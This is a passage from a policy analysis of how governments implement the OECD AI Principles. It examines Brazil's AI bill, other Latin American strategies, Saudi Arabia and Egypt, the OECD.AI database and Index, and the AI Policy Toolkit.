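The size of Brazil's 2024 plan is weak evidence of the OECD's influence. Brazil had its own reasons to want computing power and domestic AI companies, and most large economies made similar plans in these years. The 2021 strategy was explicitly linked to the Principles but had no clear funding, and the money that followed three years later probably came for other reasons.

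### Brazil's AI bill

In 2023, Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced bill 2338/2023, a proposed general AI law. It draws on both the OECD and the European Union, whose contributions are fairly easy to tell apart.

The OECD's contribution is clearest in the list of principles near the start of the bill. In the original text, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the list opens with inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, which is the OECD's first heading translated into Portuguese. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that combination separately. Later items cover transparency and explainability, robustness and security, and accountability. The bill treats the traceability of decisions over a system's life cycle as a means of accountability, much as OECD principle 1.5 does.

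The drafters went further than the OECD in places, including due process, the right to contest a decision and full compensation for damage in their list. These terms are closer to legal language than to the wording of an international policy standard, and they depend on people being able to sue.

The bill's regulatory mechanisms look European. *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), by the law firm Covington, described the bill as "modeled on the EU AI Act". Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the version the Senate passed would assign each system to a risk category based on its effects on human life and fundamental rights, with separate rules for each category. The bill would ban uses with excessive risk. Tersandro Vilela, writing in BSB Capital, gives the examples of weapons that select and attack targets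 without human intervention and systems that predict crimes. The OECD AI Principles contain no risk categories or bans.

Other parts of Brazil's AI bill have no obvious source in either text. One would require AI developers to pay rights holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). Brazilian artists had campaigned for clear copyright rules while the bill was in the Senate.

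Domestic pressure also led to cuts in Brazil's AI bill. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, by the civil society group Data Privacy Brasil, describes a softer version that the senator in charge of the text produced in November 2024. At the request of the national industry confederation, he removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' part in assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights. Data Privacy Brasil had objected to the weakening of the bill.

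Ensuring a fair transition for workers is among the Recommendation's firmer duties, but each government chooses its own steps, so Brazil could drop these clauses and still comply. When an organised industry wanted them removed, Brazil's OECD commitment gave their defenders very little basis for arguing to keep them.

The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, and it reached the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025. In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee to examine it, as Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) records. Motta and the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, later agreed to hold a plenary vote on 27 May 2026, but TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that they missed the date.

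In June, Motta said the Chamber was still drafting its text and wanted to talk to the Senate before going further (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 1 October, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*), and it was still there in early November.

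Brazil approached the end of 2026 without a general AI law, though the Senate had passed a bill. In *Brazil's AI Act*, the law firm Barbieri Advogados expected the bill to slip into 2027 if it missed the pre-election window. If the Chamber changes the text substantially, the Senate has to vote again.

Meanwhile, in December 2025, the federal government sent Congress a companion bill, 6237/2025, that would divide responsibility for AI among existing and new bodies. The government says it proposed the bill because it must be ready to implement whichever model Congress chooses. The data protection authority, ANPD, would supervise AI wherever no sectoral regulator does. It could issue binding rules on matters such as incident reports and impact assessments, as Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance* explains.

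None of this puts Brazil in breach of the Recommendation, under which governments should review existing rules but need not pass an AI law. Brazil has been slowly reviewing its rules for years.

### The other seven countries since 2022

Since the review, AI policy has also changed in most of the other countries compared. The table lists the main national documents and their dates.

| Country | Strategy or policy | Law or bill | Tie to the OECD AI Principles |
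|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | National AI Plan, 2019 | No general AI law by the end of 2025 | Adherent; had no AI principles of its own in 2022 |
| Chile | Policy of 2021, updated in 2024 | Government bill, May 2024 | Adherent; its draft principles cover the same topics and add environmental protection |
| Colombia | New national policy, February 2025 | Government bill, 2025 | Adherent; its ethical framework covers the same topics and adds children's rights |
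| Costa Rica | First strategy, for 2024–2027 | Bill, 2023 | Adherent; planned its strategy with the IDB, which has adopted the Principles |
| Mexico | Strategy of 2018, status unclear by 2022 | No general AI law by the end of 2025 | Adherent; used the Principles in recommendations on personal data |
| Peru | Draft strategy, 2021 | Law of 2023, with detailed regulation in 2025 | Adherent; its draft proposed a unit to monitor the ethical use of AI |
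| Uruguay | Strategy for 2024–2030 | Law of 2023 that provides for the strategy | Not confirmed as an adherent; cites the Principles in a document on transparency |

The explicit references in the last column come from Mexico, which adheres to the Principles, and Uruguay, which did not when it wrote its first strategy. The review establishes that Chile's and Colombia's strategies align with the Principles. Their additions show that drafters adapted shared ideas to local priorities, which makes it harder to tell which international text they started from.

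Costa Rica published its national AI strategy in 2024, five years after adhering to the Principles. Adherence may have helped to keep AI on the government's agenda, but so may many other developments in those years, including the arrival of ChatGPT and the example of neighbouring countries.

Uruguay's newer strategy is broader than its first and also covers the private sector. The OECD's database entry for the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025) lists ten guiding principles and 12 lines of action, with Agesic responsible for carrying them out. CAF and UNESCO gave technical support. Of the review's six checks, the strategy meets those for specific lines of action and a responsible body, but the entry gives no budget information. Uruguay reports that it has evaluated the strategy, though it has not published the results.

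The database's list of *AI initiatives from Uruguay* does include a public-sector AI observatory that started in 2022. It provides information on government projects and tracks progress on the AI and data strategies. Uruguay has thus built something that most of the region's strategies in the review lacked, and there is no sign that it needed adherence to do so.

Peru, by contrast, had a weak plan but legislated early. Its 2021 draft did worst on the six checks, with few measurable goals. Yet in July 2023, well ahead of Brazil, its Congress passed a law to promote the use of AI, and in September 2025 the government issued a regulation that separates prohibited uses from high-risk ones. The six checks would not have predicted this because they assess how well a government has written its plan, and in Peru the binding rules came from Congress.

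## Measuring implementation, with Saudi Arabia and Egypt as test cases

The six checks that OECD/CAF applied in Latin America show how carefully a government has written its plan. The OECD relies mostly on governments' own answers to learn what they do after that.

### What governments report

The OECD has surveyed national AI policies since 2020. Twice a year it invites each participating country's national contact point to report new developments. The official fills in a structured form describing the initiative, the policy instruments it uses, and details such as its budget and target groups. The answers go into the OECD.AI policy database, which anyone can search online.

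In January 2024 the database contained 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD. The 46 adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. If all 47 were among the 70 jurisdictions, they averaged about 18 initiatives each, while the other 23 averaged about seven. It is impossible to tell from these totals whether adherents are more active on AI or their officials know the OECD better and fill in its forms more diligently.

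The database has grown quickly since then. When the OECD relaunched it as the Policy Navigator in July 2025, it had over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD's documentation for a tool released in June 2026, gives the latest count as 2,297. Governments may have launched some of the extra thousand since the relaunch, but the OECD had also made it easier to submit entries, and its staff had searched for missing initiatives and uploaded them. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether governments are doing more.

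The OECD's *Data Sharing Policy* (2025) entry illustrates what the database can and cannot establish. It describes guidelines from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body in charge of AI. Saudi Arabia's contact point added the entry on 20 August 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it in December. The policy, which dates from 2024, is active and non-binding, and is meant to let organisations share data securely while protecting privacy. The entry links it to three principles: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, and a digital ecosystem for AI. The last two still carry their 2019 headings.

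The entry lists no budget or target group. It includes no information on how many agencies have shared data under the policy, whether privacy complaints have followed or whether anyone has evaluated the results. It also includes no explanation of how voluntary guidelines on data sharing would improve fairness. It shows that the policy exists and which principles it is supposed to serve, which helps readers find policies but is weak evidence of implementation.

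OECD analysts and contact points review entries, but the OECD does not vet them for effectiveness. Submissions are also voluntary, and a government has little reason to report a programme that failed.

### The OECD's conclusion in 2024

The OECD nevertheless concluded in its 2024 report that the Recommendation "is being implemented by Adherents". Besides the database, it could draw on two of its own earlier reports. The 2021 report reviewed how governments were designing and managing AI policy, with examples for each of the five recommendations to governments. The 2023 report updated the information on strategies and looked at new AI regulation. Examples can show what a recommendation looks like in practice, but not how many governments have done something similar or whether it worked.

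The 2024 report also assesses individual principles. On principle 2.4, which covers skills and the labour market, it finds that the "evidence indicates progress", including a guide to redesigning jobs around AI. It adds that governments need to do more to monitor how AI affects the number and quality of jobs. That is quite a large gap, since without this monitoring a government cannot know whether its training programmes are helping the right people.

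For principle 2.5, on international co-operation, the evidence is a list of partnerships, summits and trade agreements, including the digital economy agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. Signing an agreement counts as implementing this principle because its aim is co-operation between governments. The same kind of evidence would be much weaker for principle 1.3, under which a person refused a loan should be able to find out why.

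The report's methodology sets no minimum level of activity for a principle to count as implemented, so almost any government with an AI policy contributes to a positive finding.

In December 2023, the OECD sent a questionnaire to its working party's delegates. Most answers about adhering to the Principles were positive, but delegates reported difficulty turning the values-based principles into practical measures, as well as a lack of technical knowledge and of money for policy work and investment. Some mentioned no example of publicising the Principles at home.

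The statement that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI is based on a question that only seven of them answered.

Some delegates asked the OECD for better monitoring, including benchmarks against which to compare countries. The OECD was already working on one.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026 to measure "national AI capabilities" and track progress in implementing the Recommendation. This composite index combines many separate statistics into overall scores. It has five dimensions, one for each recommendation to governments: research and development, the AI ecosystem, governance and policy, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. It uses 28 indicators across these dimensions, according to the foreword of the OECD technical paper.

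Getting from 28 statistics to a score takes several steps:

- Harmonise the data, so that every country's figures refer to the same thing.
- Fill gaps with estimates where a country has no figure. A country with poor statistics can then have a score that rests partly on guesswork.
- Normalise the indicators, which puts money, percentages and counts on a common scale.
- Weight the indicators according to how much each should matter.
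- Aggregate them into a score for each dimension and for the country.

A common way to normalise is to give the lowest country 0 and the highest 1, and to place the rest in between:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If research spending ranges from 10 to 60 dollars per person, a country that spends 35 dollars scores 0.5. A country's score can fall even as its spending rises if another country raises the top of the scale.

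Weights can also change which country ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A scores 0.9 on research and 0.3 on skills, while country B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If skills count double, B leads by 0.57 to 0.50. Index builders therefore test how sensitive their results are to such choices. The OECD did so, according to a summary from Ukraine's repository of academic texts, NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026).

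The OECD calculated the index for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences between countries and between the index's components. The May 2024 revision of the Principles had little time to affect either year's results.

For now the index covers only OECD members. It therefore leaves out six of the fifteen confirmed adherents in Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Middle East and North Africa: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. The OECD plans to extend it to all members of the Global Partnership on AI, which would add Saudi Arabia but apparently not Egypt or Peru.

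The index is also narrower than its designers first intended. The OECD's *AI Index* page describes a project that would be based on all ten principles, cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review of the Principles. It was supposed to assess whether policies were trustworthy and good for people, as well as innovative. The published index came out almost two years after the review and focuses on the five recommendations to governments. A country can apparently score well without anyone checking whether its AI systems respect privacy or their operators are accountable.

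This omission is understandable, because governments had to agree on the method and research spending is easier to count than respect for human rights. But it means that the index cannot be used as a measure of the whole Recommendation.

The OECD's description of the index combines capacity with implementation. In 2024 the OECD said it was building the index from its policy database and from the statistics on its website, which cover areas such as research, investment, jobs and patents. The database records what governments say they have done. The statistics mostly reflect the size and strength of a country's AI sector, which may owe little to recent policy. Korea, for example, would have many AI researchers and companies even if the OECD had never written the Principles.

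A high score is therefore weak evidence that a government has implemented the Recommendation. A change in one country's score over several years would be more informative, particularly on an indicator the government controls, such as public research funding.

### What Saudi Arabia's third place means

In December 2024 SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh that Saudi Arabia had come third in the world in the OECD's AI policy observatory, after the United States and the United Kingdom. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* presented this as recognition of the kingdom's efforts to regulate AI. But Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia third country in the world to join OECD's AI Policy* (2024), which covered the same speech, reported that Saudi Arabia was the third country to join the observatory.

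Neither newspaper explains why the country ranked third. The order of joining would be an odd thing to celebrate when 70 jurisdictions were already in the database. A count of policy entries seems more likely, because the OECD publishes such totals but does not grade the policies. This is still uncertain, because an older version of the OECD's country page, *AI in Saudi Arabia*, displayed only two policies, the national strategy and a national AI centre, though it may have shown only a selection.

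Whatever the measure was, it had nothing to do with adherence, since Saudi Arabia joined the Recommendation six months later. And if the ranking did count entries, it rewarded a government for reporting a lot. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Saudi Arabia* page, together with the OECD's *International AI Olympiad* (2025), gives an idea of how varied these entries are:

| Entry | What it is | A result that would show it worked |
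|---|---|---|
| National Data and AI Strategy | A plan to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030 | Progress against published targets |
| Responsible AI Policy | Guidance on managing risks such as bias, privacy violations and misuse | Changes that organisations made to their AI systems because of it |
| AI Principles in Media | Guiding principles for using AI to produce and distribute media content | Fewer harmful fakes, without the loss of legitimate reporting |
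| NusukAI | An assistant and translation service for pilgrims, in over 180 languages | Accuracy in each language, and pilgrims' experience of it |
| International AI Olympiad | A contest that Saudi Arabia hosted | Participants who went on to study or work in AI |

In a simple count, a pilgrims' app is worth as much as a national strategy.

Saudi Arabia adhered to the Principles in June 2025, and its contact point added entries for the data sharing policy and the Olympiad that August. Adherence may have encouraged the government to report more, but the OECD's launch of its new Policy Navigator in July could equally explain the additions.

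Saudi Arabia was active on AI governance well before it adhered. By June 2025 SDAIA had issued guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes and accredited more than 45 AI companies, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The country also had a data protection law. In the December 2024 speech, Alghamdi described setting up data offices in 23 ministries and awarding tags to organisations that follow AI ethics. He praised UNESCO's recommendation as an international framework for this work, Saudi Gazette reported. Much of this work aligns with the OECD AI Principles, but what Saudi Arabia did before adhering was not a result of adherence.

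The Responsible AI Policy of 2026 came after adherence, so the OECD Principles could have influenced it. Its summary refers to ethical principles across the AI lifecycle, accountability and misuse. The OECD text covers all of these, but they are also common elsewhere, so the drafters may have taken them from another source.

### Human rights and democratic values in an absolute monarchy

Saudi Arabia's adherence is harder to interpret under principle 1.2, which asks AI actors to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The kingdom's citizens cannot vote their government out, and its rulers are closely involved in AI policy. King Salman's government created SDAIA by royal decree in 2019 to implement the national strategy, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to Indiplomacy. The same authority promotes AI, issues ethical guidance on it and represents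 the country in the Recommendation. A citizen who thinks the state has misused an AI system has to complain about a body led by the most powerful people in the country.

The OECD asks for action against AI-amplified disinformation that also respects freedom of expression. The Saudi entry on the media principles mentions misleading content, deepfakes, "societal values" and individual rights, but not freedom of expression. Protecting societal values could mean removing a fraudulent video or removing criticism of the government, and the entry gives no way to distinguish the two.

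One objection to admitting such a government is that it gains prestige without having to change. The Saudi coverage partly supports this objection, because it presents adherence and third place in the observatory together as achievements. The Recommendation has no penalties, and the OECD's reports describe adherents mostly as a group, so a government can benefit from the association with little risk that the OECD will publicly contradict it. If governments can adhere without any particular respect for democratic values, outsiders can also infer less about the other adherents from their adherence.

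The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, takes a stricter line in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which calls for prohibitions on AI systems that undermine human rights and democratic values. A prohibition gives critics a definite act to look for, whereas a government can claim to provide the respect and safeguards in Principle 1.2 through guidance it wrote itself.

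There is still a decent case for wide membership. Companies build and sell AI across borders, and Saudi Arabia wants to be a global leader in it. Traceable datasets and the means to override a dangerous system are worth having in Riyadh as much as in Paris. Keeping Saudi Arabia out would not make its AI policy more democratic, while adherence gives other governments a text to cite when they ask for these safeguards and commits the kingdom to a public standard against which researchers can compare its conduct.

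This case is much stronger for the technical principles than for principle 1.2. An engineer under any form of government can test whether a system has a working override. Testing respect for democratic values requires courts, journalists and citizens who can safely challenge the state. The OECD could make Saudi adherence more meaningful by publishing an assessment of each country's record on principle 1.2, though its members would have to accept the same scrutiny.

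### Egypt

Egypt had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023, at least 18 months before Saudi Arabia. The OECD cites Egypt's National Council for AI as an example of how adherents organise AI policy. Some governments create a dedicated office, as the United Kingdom did. Others, including Egypt and Brazil, set up a committee of existing ministries and other groups to oversee the strategy.

The council counts as implementation in a limited sense, because the government has made a body responsible for AI. It makes a difference only if ministries change their plans and budgets because of it, which the OECD's report does not examine. The same report listed a country review of Egypt as forthcoming. An in-depth review of one country can follow up on such questions, unlike a form that the government fills in twice a year.

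### The AI Policy Toolkit

The obstacles that adherents described in 2023 were mostly practical, and the OECD's newest instrument, a toolkit, is meant to address them. The OECD's 2025 ministerial meeting launched the project. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* describes it as led by Costa Rica, which had published its own strategy five years after adhering to the Principles. Costa Rica also hosted one of the project's workshops. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, writing for the OECD when the first version came out in June 2026, argued that agreeing on principles is rarely the hardest part, and that officials have more trouble finding comparable examples of how other governments made them work.

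The OECD held four regional workshops between August 2025 and March 2026: two for Southeast Asia, one for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one for Africa. It also conducted 14 interviews, though only one participant was from the Middle East. *From dialogue to delivery* reports that Southeast Asian officials at the Bangkok workshop in spring 2026 asked whether the Toolkit could support co-ordination between ministries and how to adapt it to different national contexts. They wanted help deciding what to do first, as well as a list of what was missing.

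A government starts by choosing one or more of six policy areas: governance, research and investment, energy and computing, data, adoption, and skills. For each measure it answers "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". Different ministries can fill in different parts. The Toolkit then produces a list of gaps and priorities.

In an example from the OECD, a digital ministry finds that its country has a strategy and a national AI body but no formal oversight mechanism and no AI training for public sector workers. The ministry can then look at how other countries' policies fill those gaps. The Toolkit offers up to three examples per priority from the country's own region and up to ten worldwide. An official can open an example, ask about its funding or mandate, and check the AI-generated answer against the original page.

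The OECD built the Toolkit around policy areas instead of the ten principles because officials did not want a compliance audit. Officials also told the OECD that matching a national plan to the Principles was fairly easy but carrying out the plan was hard. This is useful for judging the OECD's 2024 report, which treated the ease of matching initiatives to the Principles as a sign of implementation.

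The same concern explains why the Toolkit does not rank countries. Participants in the Latin American workshop wanted guidance without evaluation, and asked that a blank answer not count as a failure. An official who expects a public score has a reason to tick "Yes/Implemented" for a programme that barely exists rather than admit the gap. But without rankings, outsiders cannot use the Toolkit to find out which governments are falling behind.

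The Toolkit's advice also depends on what governments have already reported. The first version's questionnaire leaves out any policy priority for which the OECD has no relevant example. The Toolkit could therefore miss a serious gap in a government's policies because no other country has documented a way to fill it. The OECD plans to collect more examples, especially from poorer countries and non-members, and to add factsheets on how to carry out policies.

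Bogantes Zamora expects to be able to cite concrete cases by mid-2027 in which the Toolkit led a country to put the principles into practice. The questionnaire alone will not identify these cases because it records whether a measure is in place, not what it has achieved.
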